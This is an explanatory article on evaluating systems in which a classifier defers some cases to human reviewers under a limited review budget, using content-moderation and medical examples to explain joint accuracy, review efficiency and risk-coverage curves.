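# Measuring the performance of human-AI systems under a limited review budget

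## How a model and human reviewers divide the cases

Many organisations use a machine-learning model to make repeated decisions of the same kind, such as which comments break a social platform's rules or which hospital patients have a disease. The model decides most cases alone. The rest go to a limited number of human reviewers, whose decision is final. Passing a case from the model to a reviewer is called deferral, and the model and reviewers together form a combined system. How well this system works depends partly on which cases go to reviewers and how many they have time for, and measures built for a model alone leave out both factors.

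Content moderation illustrates the problem well because the volumes are so large. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically with no human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The company had 3,738 human moderators for the region. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some content formats by the end of 2026. People still make some decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement (Meta, 2026).

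### From score to final decision

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a division of work that is simple enough to measure. The model gives each comment a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic. The system then computes a separate review score for each comment and ranks the comments by it. People review the highest-ranked comments, up to the review budget α, the largest share of comments that they can review. The model's verdict stands for the rest.

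Suppose 10,000 comments arrive in a day and the moderators have time for 500. Then α is 0.05. The model decides the other 9,500 alone, and its share of the cases, 0.95, is the coverage. Coverage equals 1 − α whenever the reviewers use their whole budget. (TikTok's 94.1% is a different quantity. It is a share of removals, whereas coverage also counts the uploads that the model looked at and left up.)

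The budget applies to the whole batch, so whether a comment gets reviewed depends on the other comments in it. A review score that is in the top 500 on a quiet day may not be on a busy one. The lowest score that gets reviewed is the review cutoff. In a fixed dataset, you can find it by sorting the review scores and going down the list until the budget runs out. A live platform has to set the cutoff before future comments are scored. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to set the cutoff at the percentile of a separate validation sample that matches the target coverage, such as the 95th percentile for a coverage of 0.95. If the traffic later changes, the share of cases above the cutoff drifts away from α, and the moderators end up with either a backlog or idle time.

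Kivlichan and colleagues compared two candidates for the review score. One is the toxicity score p, which sends the comments most likely to be toxic to people first. The other is the model's uncertainty, computed as p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Facebook's practice has long combined elements of both. *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the company's systems might automatically remove posts that were nearly certain to break its rules, and that less certain cases went into a ranked queue for human teams. More recently, Meta has also automated part of the other end of the scale. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company on using language models to screen out posts that it is "highly confident" break no rule.

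Real review scores also reflect factors unrelated to the model's chance of error. Meta says on its transparency site that it decides what reviewers see first by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to violate a policy. A queue ordered this way may be sensible but still score poorly on a measure that counts all wrong decisions equally.

A deferring system differs from one in which the model only advises. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a judge at a bail hearing who receives a risk score from a model. The judge decides every case and chooses how much weight to give the score. In a deferring system, either the model or a human makes each final decision. Palomba and colleagues therefore write the system as three functions, which are a model, a human expert, and a policy that assigns each case to one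 of the two. This division makes a deferring system much easier to evaluate without a new experiment. Given the model's outputs, the reviewers' decisions and the right answers, anyone can calculate what the system would have decided at any budget. The same calculation isn't possible for the judge, because it would take an experiment to find out what the judge would have done with a different score.

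### Two dials

To turn the model's scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the model labels a comment toxic. This threshold is easy to confuse with the review cutoff, because both are cutoffs on numbers from the same model. The review cutoff determines which comments the model decides without human review. The model labels those comments using the decision threshold.

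If the decision threshold is 0.5 and the review score is the uncertainty p(1 − p), a review cutoff of 0.21 sends moderators the comments with p between 0.3 and 0.7, since 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Lowering the cutoff to 0.09 widens that band to 0.1–0.9. Moderators then review more comments, and the model's verdicts on comments outside the wider band don't change.

If the cutoff returns to 0.21 and the decision threshold rises to 0.8, the queue does not change, but comments scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, which the model used to remove, now stay up. Raising the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.6 would have had no effect, because every comment in that range goes to a person anyway. Madras and colleagues represent the same arrangement as a line of scores with two cut points. The model predicts negative below the lower point, predicts positive above the upper one, and defers in between.

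The review score p(1 − p) tracks the chance of error only when the decision threshold is 0.5, because it peaks at 0.5 wherever the threshold is set. Suppose a platform removes only comments scoring above 0.8, so a comment at 0.79 stays up. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that 79% of the comments scored 0.79 really are toxic, leaving such a comment up is wrong 79% of the time. Yet its review score is only about 0.17, which ranks it below a comment at 0.5, where the decision is wrong half the time.

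### Measures for a model on its own

The usual measures of a classifier start from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts decisions by the model's prediction and the true label. Here is an invented example for 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic.

| | Model's verdict: toxic | Model's verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (100) | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Harmless comments (900) | 50 false positives | 850 true negatives |

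Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model classifies correctly, here (70 + 850)/1,000, or 92%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 70 of 120, or 58%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, here 50 of 900, or about 5.6%.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 97.6% precision for its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of those decisions that were correct. It doesn't count violations the system missed, so a system with this precision could miss few violations or many.

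All four numbers also depend on the decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but usually also flags more harmless ones. To describe the model without choosing a threshold, one can plot the results at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The areas under these curves are called the AUROC and the AUPR, respectively.

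In an example with six comments, the two toxic ones score 0.9 and 0.6, and the four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold drops from above all six scores, the toxic comment at 0.9 crosses it first, which raises recall to 1/2 and leaves the false positive rate at 0. The harmless comment at 0.7 then raises the false positive rate to 1/4. The toxic comment at 0.6 raises recall to 1, and the last three comments raise only the false positive rate, to 1. When recall is plotted against the false positive rate, the area under the steps is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 0.875.

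The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, a definition that is often easier to use. The six comments make eight such pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in seven of them, which again gives 0.875.

For the AUPR, precision is 1 when the first toxic comment crosses the threshold and 2/3 when the second does. Each accounts for half of the recall, so the area, summed in steps, is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.83. A model that ranks comments at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPR is about equal to the share of positives. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share.

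### Which errors reach a person

The model in the table makes 80 errors in 1,000 comments. We assume that reviewers have time to check 100 of these comments and, for now, that they label each one correctly. (Researchers call such a reviewer an oracle.) If 60 of the 80 errors are among the 100 reviewed comments, 20 errors remain and the combined system is 98% accurate.

A second model makes only 60 errors, so it is 94% accurate alone. But it makes most of those errors with high confidence, so only 15 rank high enough for review. That leaves 45 errors and a system accuracy of 95.5%, which is lower than the first model's system achieves, even though the second model is more accurate alone. Reviewers raise accuracy by the budget multiplied by the review efficiency, which is the share of reviewed cases that the model would have got wrong. Review efficiency is 60% for the first model and 15% for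 the second.

Confident errors are common enough to matter. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. The case may be ambiguous, for instance because the model can't tell toxic and harmless comments of that kind apart, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A score near 0.5 is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty. If a comment with a new slur or a deliberate misspelling gets a score of 0.02, its uncertainty is also about 0.02, and no moderator will see it at any ordinary budget.

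The choice of review score affects both how many errors moderators find and which kind. Ranking by toxicity fills a small queue with comments that the model would have removed. Moderators can restore the harmless ones, but they don't see toxic comments with low scores. Ranking by uncertainty selects comments with scores on both sides of 0.5, so moderators find both harmless comments the model would have removed and toxic ones it would have kept.

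Kivlichan and colleagues tested these effects in 2021 on versions of BERT, a language model that is tiny by present standards, with simulated perfect reviewers. On comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised the combined system's AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review budget they tried from 0.1% to 20%. MC Dropout, which averages ten runs of the network with random parts switched off, was sometimes the best of the five methods at picking out errors for review, as measured by review efficiency. It never produced the best combined AUROC, because its own predictions were weaker.

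*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a dispute over Meta's moderation in November 2026. Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams were down to two-thirds or half of their former staff, and that AI systems were wrongly taking down posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. These accounts could both be accurate, because Meta's figures compare AI with people, while the employees are describing a combined system whose review budget has shrunk. A better model with far fewer reviewers can leave more errors uncorrected than the old system did.

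### Where the measures come from

The idea of letting a classifier decline a case goes back at least to Chow (1957), who studied in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* how to minimise a character-reading machine's error rate for a given rejection rate, which amounts to a fixed review budget. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the general relation between errors and rejections. Later research on selective classification described such a classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. An operator can set a penalty for each rejection, cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three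 goals lead to the same kind of strategy: rank cases by expected loss and reject those above a cutoff.

In that tradition, a rejected case drops out of the calculation. Madras and colleagues included the human's decisions on those cases, an approach they called "learning to defer". In their example, a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma passes such cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should decide these cases itself, even when it is uncertain. They showed that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it is for a reviewer who never errs. In 2021, Kivlichan and colleagues again assumed a perfect reviewer, but added a constraint that moderators face in practice, a cap on how many cases people can review across the whole dataset. Since either the model or a reviewer still decides every case, the results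 can be compared directly with the ordinary accuracy and AUROC of the model alone.

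## Accuracy of the combined system at one review budget

The simplest measure of a combined system is its joint accuracy, the share of all cases that end with the right decision. Kivlichan and colleagues introduced it as "Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy", which assumes a perfect reviewer. At a review budget α, it is the share of comments that either have a review score above the cutoff, and so go to a moderator, or get the right verdict from the model.

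### Ten comments

In a small example, the model scores ten comments and labels a comment toxic if its score is above 0.5.

| Comment | Score p | True label | Model's verdict | Uncertainty p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | toxic | toxic | 0.0475 |
| B | 0.85 | harmless | toxic (wrong) | 0.1275 |
| C | 0.60 | harmless | toxic (wrong) | 0.2400 |
| D | 0.55 | toxic | toxic | 0.2475 |
| E | 0.45 | harmless | harmless | 0.2475 |
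| F | 0.40 | harmless | harmless | 0.2400 |
| G | 0.30 | toxic | harmless (wrong) | 0.2100 |
| H | 0.20 | harmless | harmless | 0.1600 |
| I | 0.10 | harmless | harmless | 0.0900 |
| J | 0.05 | harmless | harmless | 0.0475 |

The model is wrong about B, C and G, so its accuracy is 0.7. Suppose moderators have time to review two comments, which makes α 0.2. If they review comments in order of uncertainty, they see D and E, whose scores are closest to 0.5. The model was already right about both, so joint accuracy stays at 0.7. If they review comments in order of toxicity score, they see A and B and restore B, which raises joint accuracy to 0.8.

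Reviewing two comments picked at random would give a higher joint accuracy on average than reviewing the two most uncertain ones. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain no error, 21 contain one and 3 contain two, so the average joint accuracy is 0.76.

Ten invented comments can't show which review score is better in practice, but a similar reversal occurs in real data. In a 2021 study of Wikipedia comments, Kivlichan and colleagues found that ranking by toxicity gave higher joint accuracy than ranking by uncertainty once the budget exceeded about 10%, even though uncertainty gave the better AUROC throughout. They think a related crossover in review efficiency probably occurred because the models made more false positives than false negatives. The ten invented comments have the same imbalance, with two harmless comments labelled toxic and one toxic comment labelled harmless.

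Ties can also change the result. If there were time for a third review, C and F would tie for it, since both score 0.24. Of the two, only the review of C would correct an error. If moderators receive only comments that score strictly above the cutoff, they review neither C nor F, and the third review goes unused. dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) broke such ties at random in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*. Anyone reproducing a joint accuracy needs to know how the original calculation handled ties.

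### Two ways to calculate it

Both usual formulas for joint accuracy come from sorting the cases into four groups, by whether a person reviewed them and whether the model was right. When moderators review A and B, the groups look like this.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | A | B |
| Not reviewed | D, E, F, H, I, J | C, G |

With a perfect reviewer, only C and G end up wrong. The model alone would have been right about the seven comments in the left column, and review adds B. The comments that review adds are the errors in the queue, and their share of all cases is the budget times the review efficiency. So

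joint accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency.

Here that is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. For D and E the review efficiency is zero, and the result is 0.7.

The same table can also be read by rows. Every reviewed case ends up correct, and these cases make up a share α of the total. The remaining share, 1 − α, is only as accurate as the model is on those cases. So

joint accuracy = (1 − α) × accuracy on the unreviewed cases + α.

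The model is right about six of the eight comments that moderators don't see, so the combined system's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, which is again 0.8. If moderators instead review D and E, which the model gets right, the remaining comments are harder for the model on average. It is right about only five of those eight, so its accuracy on them is 0.625, below its overall accuracy of 0.7.

The review efficiency formula helps compare the benefit of a better model with that of a bigger review budget. In Kivlichan and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia comments, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples raised the accuracy of a plain BERT model from 92.3% to 94.8%. They equated this gain with the effect of a 10% review budget. Dividing 2.5 points by 0.1 gives a review efficiency of about 25%, so by that estimate moderators would have agreed with the model on about three of every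 four comments they checked.

The formula with accuracy on the unreviewed cases is useful for studies of selective classification, which usually report only that accuracy or its complement, the selective risk. dela Cruz and colleagues call the combined system's accuracy "effective accuracy" and write it as a weighted average of the model's accuracy and the human's. The formula is easy to misuse because the model's accuracy in that average must be its accuracy on the unreviewed cases. Using the overall accuracy of 0.7 instead gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76, the result for random review, no matter which two comments moderators review.

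Review efficiency doesn't show how many errors remain, so Kivlichan and colleagues also define review effectiveness, the share of the model's errors that reach a reviewer. Reviewing A and B has an efficiency of 1/2, because the model got one of the two comments wrong, and an effectiveness of 1/3, because the model made three errors in all. If we treat the review queue as a detector of model errors, efficiency is its precision and effectiveness is its recall. Reviewing all ten comments would raise effectiveness to 1 but lower efficiency to 0.3, the model's overall error rate.

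### When human review lowers accuracy

Real reviewers make mistakes, so a reviewed case isn't always a correct one. The four groups still give the answer. The unreviewed cases contribute the same number of correct decisions as before. On the reviewed cases, the human's correct decisions replace the model's. Therefore

joint accuracy = model accuracy + α × (human accuracy − model accuracy), with both accuracies in the brackets measured on the reviewed cases.

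If the human is always right, the difference in brackets equals 1 minus the model's accuracy on the reviewed cases, which is the review efficiency. The earlier formula is therefore a special case. Palomba and colleagues prove the same relation and interpret this difference as the causal effect of deferring.

Review raises joint accuracy only if humans are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Higher overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a moderator would misjudge only D among the ten comments, for an accuracy of 0.9 against the model's 0.7. If ranking by uncertainty sends the moderator D and E, the model was right about both and the moderator is right only about E, so joint accuracy falls to 0.7 + 0.2 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.6. If the same moderator reviewed A and B instead, joint accuracy would rise to 0.8.

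The accuracy that a reviewer needs therefore depends on how accurate the model is on the queue. In the earlier example with 1,000 comments and 100 reviews, the first model was 92% accurate overall but wrong on 60 of the 100 comments in its queue, so a reviewer who is right on more than 40% of them helps. The second model was 94% accurate overall and wrong on 15 of the comments in its queue, so a reviewer has to be right on more than 85% of them to help. Reviewers who are 80% accurate on either queue would raise the first system's accuracy from 92% to 96% and lower the second's from 94% to 93.5%.

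Palomba and colleagues found this with measured human decisions on a set of galaxy images, where people were less accurate than the model on the deferred cases whenever the target coverage was below 0.70.

The same comparison applies to each case separately. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the best rule for a fixed model, which goes back to Chow. The system should defer a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least c, the cost of consulting the human. If every error counts equally, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong. Reviewing a comment on which the model has a 50% chance of error and the human a 45% chance gains little, even though the model is very uncertain. A comment with chances of 30% and 2% is a better use of the moderator's time. If the human never makes errors, ranking cases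 by the model's chance of error is enough.

If reviewers make mistakes, leaving part of the budget unused can also be the right choice. Once the model is more likely than the reviewer to be right on each remaining case, further reviews lower the expected joint accuracy.

Reviews that raise accuracy may still cost more than they save. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that moderate text and short videos and pass doubtful cases to people. They assumed that reviewers catch every error they receive, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. At that ratio, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed cases are errors. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a standard uncertainty score sent 163 of about 300 test videos to reviewers. The model had made only 45 errors in total, so review efficiency was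 at most 28%. The expected cost was $80, against $42 for trusting the model on every video. A separate model trained to predict such errors reduced the number of reviews to 64 and the cost to $45, still slightly more than having no review. Judged by joint accuracy alone, both sets of reviews would have looked like improvements, because a reviewer who catches every error can't lower it.

### Random review and errors-only review

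A rise over the model's own accuracy is weak evidence that the system chose cases for review well. With a perfect reviewer, joint accuracy rises whenever the queue contains at least one error, however badly the system chose the rest. Interpreting a result requires comparing it with the joint accuracy that the same number of reviews would achieve on randomly chosen cases, and with what they would achieve if every review went to an error.

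On average, a random queue contains errors at the same rate as the whole dataset, so its expected review efficiency is the model's error rate and its expected joint accuracy is model accuracy + α × (1 − model accuracy). If reviewers see only errors, review efficiency is 1 and joint accuracy is model accuracy + α, up to a maximum of 1. The possibilities compare as follows when reviewers check two of the ten comments:

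| Comments reviewed | Review efficiency | Review effectiveness | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain (D, E) | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Random, on average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Highest scores (A, B) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Errors only (two of B, C, G) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Review ranked by toxicity score raises the model's accuracy by 0.10, and random review raises it by 0.06. Ranking by the score therefore contributes 0.04, out of a possible 0.14.

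dela Cruz and colleagues made this comparison for four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The models sorted tweets about 16 disasters, for example by whether they were useful for humanitarian aid. The models then rated how likely each of their answers was to be correct, and the 20% of answers with the lowest ratings went to a simulated perfect reviewer. Joint accuracy was higher than the model's own accuracy in every test, which nearly any choice of tweets would have achieved. The comparison with a random 20% was a harder test. The ratings passed it in every case but one: Mistral 7B's ratings did no better than random selection on tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu, even though joint accuracy had gone up there too.

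The gap between random review and errors-only review depends on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the humanitarian-aid question ranged from 74% to 90% across disasters. At 74%, reviewing a random fifth of the tweets raises accuracy to about 79% on average, while errors-only review raises it to 94%. A joint accuracy of 80% would then be six points above the model alone but only about one point above random review. At 90%, random review already gives 92%, and errors-only review reaches 100% using half the budget.

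The upper reference point often can't be reached. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the same bound for accuracy on the cases that the model keeps, and calls the distance below it the selective classification gap. When the model keeps eight comments, the best possible accuracy is 7/8, or 0.875. Ranking by uncertainty gives 0.625, a gap of 0.25. The bound assumes that a perfect confidence score could identify every error. But if people label two identical comments differently, the model must be wrong about one of them, and no score computed from the text can separate the two.

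*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports both reference points. The study used GPT-5-mini to divide the treatment histories of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, into successive lines of therapy. At each change of drugs, the model decided whether a new line had begun. It disagreed with the clinicians on 56 of 780 changes, or 7%. But a patient's history counted as correct only if every decision in it was right, and the model got roughly three in ten histories wrong.

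The simulation reviewed patients in groups of 100 and treated the clinicians' recorded decisions as the right answers. The table shows the results after 28 reviews. I calculated the joint accuracies from the reported accuracies on the other 72 patients, counting all 28 reviewed patients as correct. For random selection, this gives 0.72 × 70.1% + 28%, or 78.5%.

| How patients were chosen | Accuracy on the other 72 | Joint accuracy |
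|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 77.7% | 83.9% |
| By earlier clinician corrections | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Errors only | 93.6% | 95.4% |

The model alone gets about 69% of patients right, judging by the random-review results. Reviewing patients chosen by stated confidence adds about 15 points, but reviewing the same number at random would add more than nine. The model's confidence was a weak guide because it hardly varied, with 96% of decisions rated at least 8 out of 10. A patient's overall confidence was the product of these ratings, so it mostly reflected the length of the history. The researchers' own method is instead based on how often clinicians had overturned the model on similar changes of treatment. Reaching a joint accuracy of 95% required reviewing 44.6% of patients with this method, 62.2% with stated confidence, 81.9% with random review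 and 29.8% when only the model's errors were reviewed.

In this study, each completed review became an example in the model's instructions, so the model's verdicts on the remaining patients could change. The formula with accuracy on the unreviewed cases includes any resulting improvement, but the formula with review efficiency does not, because it starts from the model's original accuracy.

Both reference points change when reviewers make mistakes. Random review gives a weighted average of the two overall accuracies, (1 − α) × model accuracy + α × human accuracy. For the moderator who misjudges only D, that is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If people are less accurate than the model overall, random review makes the system less accurate on average than the model alone, so it is easier to beat.

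The upper reference point now depends on how many of the model's errors a human would correct. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), the model was right on about 85% of images and a human on 81.9%. A system that always chose whichever of the two was right would reach 95.8%, so the human must have been right on about 72% of the images that the model got wrong. Pairing the model with a second, more accurate machine classifier raised the upper reference point by less, because the two machines shared more of their errors.

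Reviewing only wrong answers may still do little good if the errors are hard to correct. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and the budget allowed 144 reviews. One ranking used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. Another also used how serious the error was and how easy it would be to fix. Both had a review effectiveness of about 40%, the highest possible with 144 reviews and 360 errors. With a perfect reviewer, both would raise accuracy from 50% to about 70%.

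Park and colleagues then counted a reviewed error as fixed only if a set rule could correct it from the available evidence. That left about 43 corrections for the risk ranking and 102 for the other ranking, which gives joint accuracies of about 56% and 64%. The rule can't fix overstated claims or wrong conclusions. Human reviewers would correct some of these, so the real difference between the two rankings could be smaller.

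## Coverage curves and why results are reported across budgets

Joint accuracy describes a combined system at one review budget. Many papers on deferral calculate it, or a related measure, at every possible budget and plot the results as a curve. These measures differ in which errors they include and in the number of cases in the denominator, so the same system can have quite different curves in two papers.

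### Building a curve

To build a curve, an evaluator takes a set of cases with known right answers and sorts them by review score, highest first. The evaluator calculates the measure with the model deciding every case, then passes the cases to humans one at a time in that order, recalculating after each, until humans decide everything. Ten cases therefore give eleven points. Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu (2023), in *Expert load matters*, follow this procedure and use the model's confidence in each case as the next cutoff, so they don't have to choose a grid of cutoffs in advance.

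A coverage curve depends on each case's position in the list, not on the size of its score. Sangalli and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models that each classify five cases and get three right. Both have the same calibration error, a measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. But their wrong answers are at different positions in the two lists, so one model is at least as accurate as the other on the cases it keeps at every budget, and more accurate at some.

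Ranking the ten comments from the previous section by toxicity score sends them to moderators in order from A to J. Ranking them by uncertainty sends them in the order D, E, C, F, G, H, B, I, A, J, with ties broken alphabetically. The model is wrong about B, C and G. The table shows two measures as the number of reviews grows. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the unreviewed comments, and generalized risk is the number of those errors divided by all ten comments.

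| Comments reviewed | Coverage | Selective risk (toxicity ranking) | Generalized risk (toxicity ranking) | Selective risk (uncertainty ranking) | Generalized risk (uncertainty ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
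| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.3 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 0 |

For example, if moderators review three comments in order of toxicity, they see A, B and C. The model decides the other seven and is wrong only about G, so selective risk is 1/7 and generalized risk is 1/10.

Ties affect curves as well as single points. If moderators happened to review F before C in the uncertainty ranking, selective risk after three reviews would be 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.29.

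### What each curve counts

The common curves have similar horizontal axes. Their vertical axes leave out different things.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What the vertical axis leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk–coverage | Coverage | Selective risk | Everything that happens to reviewed cases |
| Accuracy–rejection | Share of cases the model rejects | Accuracy on the cases the model keeps | The same |
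| Confidence operating characteristic | Share of cases sent to a human | Accuracy on the cases the model keeps | The same |
| Generalized risk | Coverage | Model errors on the cases it keeps, divided by all cases | Reviewers' errors |
| Joint risk | Coverage | Model and human errors together, divided by all cases | Whether an error is a false alarm or a miss |
| Joint F1 | Coverage | F1 score of all final decisions | Negative cases correctly left alone |

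The top three rows describe one curve drawn in different ways. Flipping a risk–coverage curve horizontally and vertically gives an accuracy–rejection curve. Sangalli and colleagues' confidence operating characteristic curve is the same curve, named by analogy with the ROC curve. Their contribution was to train neural networks to raise the curve directly.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain the difference between the two risks in terms of probability. Selective risk estimates the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the model kept the case. Generalized risk estimates the chance that a case is both kept and wrong, which makes it equal to selective risk multiplied by coverage. A patient who has just received a diagnosis from the model needs the selective risk. A hospital that wants to know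 how many undetected errors to expect per thousand patients needs the generalized risk. (Some papers plot the same quantity as an "error-retention curve".)

Selective risk is also unstable at low coverage, because its denominator is a small number of cases. In one of Traub and colleagues' examples, an image classifier made 446 errors on its test set. Four of them, all high-confidence errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, produced the first four peaks in its risk–coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 0.27. On a generalized-risk curve, every error adds the same small step.

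None of the measures so far includes the reviewers' decisions. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argued that choosing which cases to automate depends on estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) combined both kinds of error in one curve. It plots joint risk, which adds the model's errors on the cases it handles to the doctors' errors on the cases they receive. Joint risk equals the model's error rate at a coverage of 1 and the doctors' error rate at a coverage of 0.

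The formula works only if both terms are shares of all cases. Suppose the moderator from the previous section, who misjudges only D, reviews the four comments with the highest toxicity scores. The model is wrong about one of the six comments left to it, and the moderator is wrong about one of the four reviewed. Adding these two error rates gives 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42, but the joint risk (1 minus joint accuracy) is 2/10, because two of the ten comments are misjudged.

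Joint F1 depends on the kind of errors as well as their number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Konuk and colleagues calculate it from the whole system's final decisions as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The model alone has two true positives (A and D), two false positives and one false negative, so its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. After the same four reviews, the moderator has removed both false positives but has let the toxic comment D stay up. This leaves one true positive and two false negatives, so F1 falls to 2/4, or 0.50. Accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so whether the reviews helped depends on which curve is used.

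### Why deferring everything can look best

Selective risk leaves deferred cases out of both its numerator and its denominator, and it doesn't count the human decisions on those cases. If the review score works well, the deferred cases are harder than average, so the risk on the remaining ones keeps falling as more are deferred. Konuk and colleagues object that such a curve makes it seem best for the model always to abstain. In the ten-comment table, selective risk reaches zero after seven reviews, but moderators are then deciding seven of the ten comments, and selective risk doesn't measure how well they decide them.

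Selective risk falls steadily with more reviews only if the ranking is good all the way down the list. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the confidence cutoff never lowers accuracy on the kept cases if, and only if, the cases in any band of confidence are on average no more accurate than all the cases above that band. The toxicity ranking of the ten comments does not meet this condition. After three reviews, the next comments in line are D, E and F, and the model is right about all three. The four comments behind them include G, which the model gets wrong. Reviewing D, E and F therefore raises selective risk from 0.14 to 0.25, even though no decision has become worse.

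Doku found similar reversals in film-rating data when the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones. When the system used the number of past observations as its confidence signal, accuracy on the kept predictions dropped as often as when it withheld predictions at random. Signals that accounted for how recent the data were, or for disagreement among several models, reduced the number of drops but didn't eliminate them.

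Dividing by all cases removes these reversals, but deferring everything still looks best. Passing another case to a human can remove a model error from the count but never add one, so generalized risk is always lowest at a coverage of 0. Joint accuracy with a perfect reviewer is 1 minus generalized risk, so it is always highest there. A curve can have its best point in the middle only if it counts reviewers' mistakes or penalizes the use of their time.

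When the curve includes the moderator's mistakes, additional reviews can lower accuracy. For the moderator who misjudges D, reviewing the first three comments in order of toxicity score raises joint accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. Reviewing the fourth, D, lowers it to 0.8. Reviewing the seventh, G, returns it to 0.9, where it stays, so three reviews achieve the same accuracy as ten. If the moderator also misjudges I, reviewing all ten comments gives 0.8, the moderator's own accuracy, but reviewing only the first three still gives 0.9. At that budget, the combined system is more accurate than either the model or the moderator alone, which researchers call complementarity.

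On a joint-risk plot, the random-review baseline from the previous section is a straight line from the model's error rate to the humans'. With a useful review score, the curve falls below that line. Complementarity requires the curve to fall below both error rates at some budget.

### The ovarian ultrasound study

Konuk and colleagues tested these joint curves on the diagnosis of ovarian tumours. Their data comprised 17,119 ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of tissue. Sixty-six doctors, 33 of them experts with more than five years of experience, had assessed the exams, with about 14 assessments per exam. The human side of the curve was based on these recorded decisions, so it didn't have to assume a perfect reviewer.

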